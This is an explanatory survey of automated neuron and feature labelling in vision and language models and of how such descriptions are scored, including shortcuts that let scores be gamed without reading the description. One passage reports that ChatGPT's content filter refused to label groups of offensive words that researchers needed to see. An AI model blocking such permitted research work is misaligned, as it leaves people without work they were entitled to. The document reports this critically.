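Large models have too many units for people to label by hand, so since 2022 researchers have increasingly automated the labeling. People still write the examples that the labeling model learns from, judge a sample of its labels, or look for incorrect ones.

### Learning from 60,000 human descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that trains a model to describe neurons in image networks. MILAN writes its own phrases, while Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas can only use concepts from a fixed list. One of MILAN's phrases, "splashes of water", has no clear equivalent on those lists.

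MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active region marked in each. To collect training data, Hernandez and colleagues showed crowd workers such images for about 20,000 neurons from seven image models and asked what the marked regions had in common. Three people described each neuron, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

They trained two models on these descriptions. A captioner looks at the exemplars *E* and estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe them as *d*. A small language model, which sees no images, estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest **pointwise mutual information** (PMI):

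pmi(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

One neuron in the study was active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Suppose the two models gave these invented probabilities for three possible descriptions:

| Description | Probability given the exemplars | Probability for any neuron | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.3 | −0.83 |
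| grass around animals | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 6.9 | −0.46 |
| grass animals | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 9.2 | −3.68 |

The captioner alone would output "animals", but people use that word for many neurons, so it reveals little about this one. "Grass around animals" is half as likely as "animals" given these exemplars but 200 times rarer overall, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the exemplars is much higher.

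The third row shows a weakness of plain PMI, which raises the score of any phrase that people rarely use, including ungrammatical ones. Hernandez and colleagues found that it discouraged common words such as "the" and produced disfluent descriptions. They therefore multiplied log *p*(*d*) by 0.2 and applied the formula only to candidates that already had a high probability under the captioner. The last column shows the scores with the 0.2 weight, and "grass around animals" now ranks first.

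### How closely MILAN agrees with people

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of training at a time and compared the descriptions of its neurons with human ones. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts through the BERT vectors of their words and is 1 for identical texts:

| Network left out | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
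| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, trained on Places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, trained on Places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Part of MILAN's lead over Network Dissection may come from style, because MILAN learned its phrasing from the same pool of annotators, while Network Dissection produces one-word labels. The captioner also has this advantage, so the contribution of PMI is the difference between the last two columns, 0.01 to 0.08.

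MILAN's descriptions fail in several ways. It labeled one neuron "noodle dishes", though the neuron's exemplars included brass instruments. It gave a neuron that responds to sea life the vague label "similar color patterns". It labeled a neuron that responds to crowds "athletes", which describes the rest of the picture rather than the marked region.

### Using the descriptions to find face neurons

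Some image datasets blur faces to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether models trained on blurred photographs still develop neurons that respond to faces. They used MILAN to describe neurons in 12 such models and in their counterparts trained on ordinary photographs. Then they manually inspected every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".

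After MILAN narrowed the search, people identified 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces. Several of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, so blurring had not prevented the models from learning these distinctions. The counts may well be too low, because nobody would have inspected a face neuron that MILAN had described as "athletes".

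In another experiment, MILAN's descriptions helped to correct a model. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random class names in the corner. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as responding to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 when the researchers chose the number of deletions without using images with random class names. The same procedure gained less than one point when it ignored the descriptions. This is better evidence for the descriptions than agreement with annotators, because removing the neurons they identified had the expected effect.

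### ChatGPT on BERT's word groups

MILAN had to be trained on thousands of human descriptions, but a general-purpose language model can name a group of words without such training. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, tested this on the word groups from BERT's last layer that people had already labelled. They gave ChatGPT the words in each group and asked for a short label.

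Three people then judged the labels. They found 90.7% acceptable and considered about three quarters of those precise, so roughly two thirds of all the labels met both criteria. The judges agreed well on whether a label was acceptable but much less on whether it was precise.

Mousi and colleagues also asked people to compare ChatGPT's labels with the earlier human ones. They judged ChatGPT's label to be at least as good in 75.5% of cases, which includes ties. ChatGPT's labels may have seemed better because they were ordinary phrases, which are easier to read than the hierarchical codes the human annotators had written.

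ChatGPT failed in ways that human annotators had not. Its content filter blocked some groups of offensive or violent words, which are among the groups someone checking a hate-speech detector would most want to see. To keep costs down, it also received only the words, whereas the human annotators could read the sentences containing them. Adding the sentences improved many of the poor labels.

The gain in scale was large. Mousi and colleagues released labels for 39,000 groups from several models, whereas the human annotators had covered 279.

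### Names for groups that people couldn't name

ChatGPT also labelled 21 of 26 groups that the human annotators had found uninterpretable, and Mousi and colleagues judged these labels accurate. ChatGPT may have recognised obscure names or places that the annotators didn't know. But a language model asked for a label will nearly always supply one, and a reader given a plausible label may start to see a connection between the words. A control with random groups of words, like Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sentences, would help to distinguish these explanations.

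The wording of a request can make the problem worse. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* uses a language model to explain how one sentence relates to a group of similar sentences. In its prompt, the paper asks the model whether there is any common relation, then immediately asks for a specific summary of the most prominent one, which presupposes that a relation exists. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, could answer "no" or "don't know".

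Researchers now check whether the concepts that automated systems use to label text mean something to people or merely sound fluent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an automated system that annotated 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The paper includes a human study of this question.

### One sentence for every neuron

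Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work on language models follows. They recorded a neuron's activation on each token of a text, then gave the tokens and activations to GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what activates the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). For a neuron in the running example, GPT-4 might receive high activations for "walked" and "strolled" and zeros for "home" and "slowly", and answer "past-tense verbs for moving on foot".

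OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, came with descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. Human contractors provided the standard of comparison by writing their own descriptions and evaluating others. According to AI Singapore's repost of the announcement, the vast majority of the machine-written descriptions scored poorly, and even GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions that had looked most reliable.

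Later researchers applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders, whose features are even more numerous, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). At this scale, a person can read only a tiny sample of the output. The lack of a fixed vocabulary is also a drawback, because the model doesn't have to choose between set labels such as "verbs", "past-tense verbs" and "words about travel", and can produce whichever phrase its training makes most natural.

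*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) adds a check before accepting a description. Its method, SASC, works on any module that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron. It finds the short phrases that produce the highest values and prompts a language model for several summaries of them. A language model then writes new text to fit each summary, and SASC keeps the summary whose text raises the module's output most.

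The researchers tested SASC on 54 artificial modules, each of which they had built to respond to a known topic, so they could tell whether it recovered the right answer:

| Setting | SASC | Summary of top phrases only |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Restricted set of phrases | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Noise added to the output | 67.9% | 45.6% |

SASC's lead is largest with noise, which makes sense because noise can push unrelated phrases to the top of the list, and a description based on those phrases will fail on new text. The restricted setting shows that the method still depends on the text it starts with. Each artificial module has only one topic, so these results give little evidence of how SASC would handle a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

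### Agents that propose and revise

Bills and colleagues found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) turn this into a repeated procedure, using a system of language models that can run code and record activations.

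For each candidate description of a feature, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model and rates the description on seven measures. Some compare activations on the two sets of prompts, and others are a language model's ratings of how well the description fits the examples. The system then revises the description based on the measures where it scored worst and tests it again.

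One feature was first described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, all the revised descriptions mentioned informal French, which the first had missed and which was the main thing that activated the feature. For another feature, the descriptions "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored almost equally well, so the system reported both and marked the feature as having several meanings.

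Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how often a revision ranked above the first description:

| Model writing the descriptions | Features | First description best | A revision best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently improves on a single attempt, but these figures don't show that. The first description competes with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are close to that rate, but GPT-4o mini is well below it, so its first descriptions won more often than expected by chance.

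The procedure could still be useful, because the best of five attempts should usually beat a single one if the measures are sound. But the system might do as well by writing five independent descriptions and choosing among them. Comparing the two methods would show whether the failed tests help it write better descriptions.

The system also writes its own tests, so a description that is too narrow can pass. Suppose a feature responds to all past-tense verbs and the proposed description is "past-tense verbs for moving on foot". The 12 positive prompts would all activate the feature, and the description would fail only if the negative prompts included a verb such as "sang". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the results depend on the model's ability to write informative tests, which is weaker for abstract features.

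A person specifies what to look for, such as features related to Spanish, and a second component finds candidates by comparing activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts. Like a probe, this component needs prompts already labeled by group. The first pass returns far too many features, and a language model discards between 96% and 99.8% of them. The component also worked on ordinary neurons in a model with few connections, where it recovered neurons that other researchers had identified by hand.

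### Finding the descriptions that failed

When language models both write and score descriptions, an error can pass through both steps unnoticed. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool that again includes a person in this process. They tried it on 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models described each feature, and each description received three automatic scores.

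The tool groups similar phrases from the three descriptions so that users can see where the models agree. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people code the same material and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Agreement between language models may be a weaker sign, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues added the scores partly for this reason.

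A user works in three stages. In the first, the user compares pairs of features that may divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the problem only when reading the examples for both features together. In the second stage, the user checks whether the descriptions of a single feature match its examples. In the third, the user decides why a description failed.

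Nobody can do this for 16,384 features, so the tool suggests which ones to inspect and trains a classifier on the user's answers to label the rest. Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the task and made between 138 and 168 judgements. These are the totals after automatic labelling:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
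| Well explained | Descriptions fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | Examples share no pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | Descriptions omit a shared word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | Descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three concluded that most failures came from the features, not from the models that described them. If so, better prompts would help little, and retraining the sparse autoencoder would help more. But Kim and colleagues note that features with several meanings may belong in their own category. Some of the 7,000 or so "noisy" features might therefore respond to two or three clear but unrelated things.

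The experts' totals for missed syntax differ by a factor of 17. Each total is based on only three to six features that an expert labelled by hand, and the classifier extended those labelling decisions to all the other features. Its inputs are 11 numbers for each feature, such as the feature's scores and how far the three descriptions agree, and don't include the text of the examples or descriptions. These numbers may not distinguish a missed word ending from a missed topic.

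To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues took the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One of the researchers assigned reference labels after consulting a language model's labels and reasons, so the standard is not independent of either the tool's makers or a machine. They report the F1 score averaged over the five categories:

| Source of the labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
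| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, with automatic labelling | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, automatic labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert using the tool does only slightly better than the automatic scores alone, but the two make different errors. The scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. Human checking therefore helps people who want to avoid relying on meaningless features. However, the experts also rejected more good descriptions, identifying 55% to 75% of the well-explained features compared with 84% for the scores.

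Most of the gain from combining the three experts' labels comes from how the researchers chose the test set, so the result is weaker evidence for adding reviewers than it appears. Every feature in the set has a hand label from at least one expert, so combining the three replaces all the automatic labels. The other 16,000 or so features have no hand labels. However, the tool is designed to send difficult features to the experts, so the automatic labels may be better on those other features than on the test set.

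The order in which people see the evidence also matters. Two of the experts read a feature's examples before looking at the machine's phrases. The third read the phrases first and later had to reverse three decisions. For one feature, this expert searched the examples for the machine's phrase "missing", found few matches and rejected the descriptions. But the examples expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues recommend that such tools make users look at the examples first.

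DECODE diagnoses problems, but Kim and colleagues leave rewriting the descriptions and retraining the autoencoder to others. The experts asked for more ways to check a label. One wanted to type in new text and see if the feature became active, because the 20 stored examples weren't always enough to tell what it responded to.

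## Testing whether a description is right

A description of a neuron implies which inputs should activate it. If a neuron responds to past-tense verbs for moving on foot, it should be active on "walked" and "strolled" and inactive on "sang" and "home". Researchers can test a description by using it to predict activations, by collecting new examples of the concept, or by asking people whether the description fits. A description that passes one of these tests may fail another.

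### Predicting activations from the description

In the **simulation** test that Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model receives the description and a text, but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

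The sums run over all tokens, and *ā* and *p̄* are the averages. Here are two descriptions of an invented neuron:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "past-tense verbs" | Predicted from "past-tense verbs for moving on foot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| strolled | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sang | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| badly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.70** | **0.99** |

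The broader description scores lower only because the text contains "sang". If the text had no past-tense verb like that one, both descriptions would have scored the same.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* added two simpler tests. In **detection**, the scoring model takes a description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron or feature is active anywhere in the passage. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the description. Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, cites estimates of $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $3,600 for simulation, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

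The usual score for both is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages the model accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. With 20 activating passages and 5 others, a model that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Collecting new examples of the concept

Another way to test a description is to find new inputs that fit it and see whether the neuron responds. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, did this for a network that classifies photographs of scenes. They got their descriptions from **concept induction**, which searches for a logical expression that separates two sets of examples.

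For each of 64 neurons, the positive set *P* contained the images on which the neuron reached at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative set *N* those on which it reached at most 20%. People had already labelled the objects in the images. A program linked these labels to a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories and looked for an expression, such as "mountain and bushes", that was true of the positive images and false of the negative ones. It scored each expression by its coverage:

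coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / (all images in *P* and *N*)

A useless label can have high coverage. If 10 images are positive and 690 are negative, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 690/700, or 0.986.

Dalal and colleagues therefore searched Google Images for each label and ran the images through the network. One neuron's label, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 new images activated the neuron. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its new images activated the neuron, and 20 of the 50 labels were confirmed. GPT-4 also wrote labels from the object names, and its labels were confirmed for 27 neurons, though it often repeated labels such as "living room" and "kitchen".

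### A neuron for snowy mountains

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and set of scenes, and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. Neuron 0, labelled "snowy mountain", was active on 95% of the new images of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of the other images.

The paper describes the second figure as the share of snowy-mountain images that activate a different neuron. Dalal and colleagues, whose procedure the paper follows, define it as the share of images found with other labels that activate this neuron. Their definition is almost certainly the right one, because the paper's statistical test compares images found with the neuron's label to those found with other labels.

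Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 images show a snowy mountain. The neuron would be active on 95 of them and on about 5,200 of the other 9,900. Only 1.8% of the images that activate it would then show a snowy mountain, compared with 1% of all images. The same calculation for four of the confirmed labels gives:

| Label | Active on images of the concept | Active on other images | Activating images that show the concept, if 1% of all images do |
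|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy mountain | 95.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Fence | 98.8% | 77.9% | 1.3% |
| Crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% | 3.4% |
| Dishwasher | 96.2% | 24.6% | 3.8% |

"Crosswalk" is a better summary of when its neuron is active than "fence" is, even though "crosswalk" barely passes the 80% rule and "fence" passes easily. The rule doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't use the third column.

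The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" does respond more strongly to snowy mountains. On held-out images, its median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other images. Since 53% of the other images counted as active, the cut-off for "active" can't have been above 0.23. The other neurons' medians also fit a cut-off at or just above zero, although Dalal and colleagues state a threshold of 80% of the maximum in their tables. They thus chose the label to separate strong activations from weak ones, but tested it by counting almost any activation as active.

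A higher cut-off would probably make the label look better. But even if it kept 80% of the snowy mountain images and only 5% of the others, snowy mountains would make up just 14% of the activating images. The label also doesn't distinguish this neuron from five others in the same layer that received the same label.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

People who judge descriptions usually see the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this measures only the share of activating inputs that fit the description. The fresh-image test measures the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron. They illustrate the difference with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on the pets:

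| Description | Activating images that fit | Fitting images that activate | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

For a unit that responds to pets, raters who saw only the top images would accept the label "animal", which is too broad, as readily as "pet". A test that used only new images of the labelled concept would accept "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Network Dissection uses, is lower when a label is too broad or too narrow.

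Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks on the scores themselves. They start with a neuron's correct or best-matching concept and a list of the inputs that carry it. The *missing labels* test removes half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The *extra labels* test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall both times. They applied the tests to vision and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1:

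| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random sample of inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

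Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, including a second version run on idealised neurons: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well predictions find the positive cases across all cut-offs.

Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 50 inputs out of 100,000 that carry its concept. Wrongly labeling 50 more inputs as carrying the concept lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%, because the other 99,900 inputs still count as correct, but it lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoder features are active on few inputs by design, so accuracy is a particularly poor way to score their descriptions.

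The last two rows of the table matter most for language models. Bills and colleagues and later studies of sparse autoencoders computed correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Oversampling the top texts makes the score more like a rating based only on those texts, so it often fails to penalise a description that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found many errors in descriptions with very high simulation scores.

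Tests on generated examples have the opposite weakness because they can accept descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a model writes 20 sentences about dogs and researchers compare them with sentences from an ordinary corpus. Some of the ordinary sentences also mention dogs but count as negatives. Researchers therefore tend to choose scores that tolerate these missing labels, such as the difference in mean activation, but those scores also tolerate descriptions that are too narrow. SASC checks its descriptions on generated text and uses a variant of the difference in mean activation.

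Passing the sanity checks is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passes them, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. Adding a constant to every activation can therefore change the score, even though the differences between activations stay the same.

### Neurons and functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of most hidden neurons, but each neuron in a classifier's final layer has a known one, the class it represents. Oikarinen and colleagues used these final-layer neurons to test whether a score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones. They scored every pairing of a neuron and a description, then computed the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing.

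Correlation did best, at 0.88. IoU and F1 reached 0.81, and the share of activating inputs that fit the description reached 0.67. Correlation fell to 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs, so the choice of inputs mattered as much as the choice of formula. Final-layer neurons are an easy case because training pushes each one to match a single named class. A score that works on them could still do badly on a hidden neuron with several meanings.

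Another option is to write the function first, so that its correct description is known. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, tests interpretability methods on such functions. For example, suppose a function returns 1 for past-tense verbs and 0 for other words. A method that describes it as "verbs" is clearly wrong, but if the method gave that description of a BERT neuron, we wouldn't know whether the neuron responds to verbs in general or the description is too broad. The 54 artificial modules used to test SASC follow the same principle.

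Such tests measure how reliable a description method is, not whether its description of any particular neuron is right. The result applies to a real network only to the extent that the artificial functions resemble its neurons.

People can also write reference descriptions, which Hernandez and colleagues compared with MILAN's. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this comparison unreliable because a neuron may have no single correct description. Two phrases can each describe a different half of what activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues prefer to compare every description with the neuron's activations, and point out that a description need not be text. In one 2023 study, the description was a set of highly activating images, and raters judged whether a new image resembled them.

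### Scoring a description without reading it

Even a sound formula can mislead if the test items reveal the answer. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The runs came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and the scores language models gave those descriptions.

Neuronpedia cuts each activating example to 17 tokens, centred on the token with the highest activation. In the sample, 91.3% of these examples had their peak on the ninth token. The software marks the strongly activating tokens in activating examples, so the ninth is nearly always marked. In non-activating examples, it marks tokens at random but uses the same random seed each time, so the marks land in the same places and rarely on the ninth token.

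A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked can therefore be applied without the description or the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given both.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced the originals. If the marks in the non-activating examples were instead spread evenly at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer beat the language models in clearly more than half of the runs. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so it doesn't depend on that inference. It scored 0.969; non-activating examples averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9.

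The cue that gives away the answer varies between sets of test items. In 27 newer runs on features of Gemma-2-2B, the peak could be anywhere in a longer passage, and the centre rule scored only 0.552. Predicting the answer from the number of marks still worked, with a balanced accuracy of 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

Chen also looked at OpenAI's simulation data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. For each neuron, the files list the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in these five passages and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. Still, it is possible to beat GPT-4's score without knowing which words activate the neuron.

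This is possible because the correlation has two parts:

*r* = *r*_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*_b η η̂

The first part reflects how well the predictions pick out the right tokens within each passage, measured by the correlation *r*_w. The second reflects how well they pick out the right passages, measured by the correlation *r*_b. η² and η̂² are the shares of variance in the real and predicted activations that lie between passages. If a prediction is constant within each passage, η̂ = 1, so the first part vanishes and the score can't exceed η. In OpenAI's data, η averaged 0.288, so a modest simulation score may mean only that a description identifies the right topic.

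### How much the shortcuts matter

The language models may not have used a shortcut even if the data contains one. For each of three scoring models, Chen found 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. Each model got 14 or 15 of them right, which suggests that the models were not simply following the mark, though 16 items is a small sample. It is still unclear whether they used the number of marks.

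Chen also tested whether the centred snippets change which features look well described. The experiment covered 49 features and used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on ordinary passages without the shortcut. But the two rankings of features were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. By the criterion set in advance, the experiment did not show that the shortcut distorts the ranking. The difference in average scores doesn't isolate the shortcut's effect, because the ordinary passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text.

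The danger is clearer when a scorer is trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the snippets to predict which tokens would be active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model scored 0.438 when trained with the descriptions left blank. On ordinary passages, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193.

### Repairing the tests

Chen recommends reporting, next to every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the descriptions. Another useful control is to shuffle the descriptions among the features, which should lower the score of any model that uses them. On passages cut at random points, where position alone does not reveal the peak, Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models evidently used the descriptions.

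For fuzzing, the marks in non-activating examples should follow the same pattern as those in activating ones. The best balanced accuracy that any rule can reach from the marks alone is ½(1 + *D*), where *D* measures how different the two patterns are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the patterns are identical, this accuracy is ½, the same as guessing. Chen derived this fix but did not build a test that uses it.

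Others try to discard wrong descriptions before publishing them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a method for image networks that works in three steps:

1. Keep only neurons whose activation at the 99th percentile is far above their median, and collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. Group similar image regions and match each group to concepts from a list, so that one neuron can have several labels.
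3. Generate new images of each concept and count how many push the neuron into the top 1% of its usual range.

For one neuron, the second step proposed the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". 26% of the images generated for the first label and 98% of those generated for the second strongly activated the neuron.

Across neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average rate of 86.3%, against 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. Much of this gain comes from selection. The method computes an average rate, discards the labels below it, and averages the rest. For example, four labels with rates of 20%, 60%, 80% and 100% average 65%. Dropping the two below 65% raises the average to 90% without improving any label. Without the verification step, the method scored 72.9%. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with 57.9%,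 though it still excludes neurons without a clear preference.

Discarding bad labels is useful, provided readers know how many neurons end up without one. The top-1% cut-off is also much stricter than the one in the snowy-mountain study. But the test measures only the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, so the label "black cat" would pass the test for a neuron that responds to all cats. Generated images can also differ from the images the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the average rate fell to 75.5%.

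Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two measurements to catch both kinds of error. Generated inputs can show how often the concept activates the neuron, and human raters can judge how many of the activating inputs fit the concept. The F1 score combines the two shares and is low if either one is low.

### Testing probe labels and named groups

A probe produces one number for each input, so all of these tests apply to it. Testing a probe on held-out words is already a form of detection with human labels. Oikarinen and colleagues included linear probes in their sanity checks, and their results suggest reporting F1 or IoU when a property is rare, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

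A label that assigns tense to neurons 41 and 310 needs a further test, because neuron 310 may only correct for noise in neuron 41. In that case, activations simulated for neuron 310 from the description "tense" would have a near-zero correlation with its real activations, while a probe that uses both neurons would still predict tense well.

For groups of words, membership in the group counts as activation. Sajjad and colleagues' automatic matching depends only on the share of a group's words that have a property, which corresponds to the share of activating inputs that fit a description. That score never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels. A group of town names would match "proper noun" even though nearly all proper nouns are in other groups. IoU would be low here, but it would also be low for any group that is a genuine subdivision of a category, so it is better suited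 to testing specific names for groups than to counting matches with broad tags.

The people who judged names for BERT's groups could see the words in each group. Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Mousi and colleagues report a detection test, in which someone sees only the name and tries to pick out the group's members from other words. Such a test would be most informative if the other words came from neighbouring groups.

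Testing the description on new inputs would also work, but some rule must first assign each new word to a group. The classifier that Dalvi and colleagues trained is one such rule. Running new sentences containing "father", "actress" and "queen" through BERT and this classifier could show whether the group named "feminine roles" is really about care.
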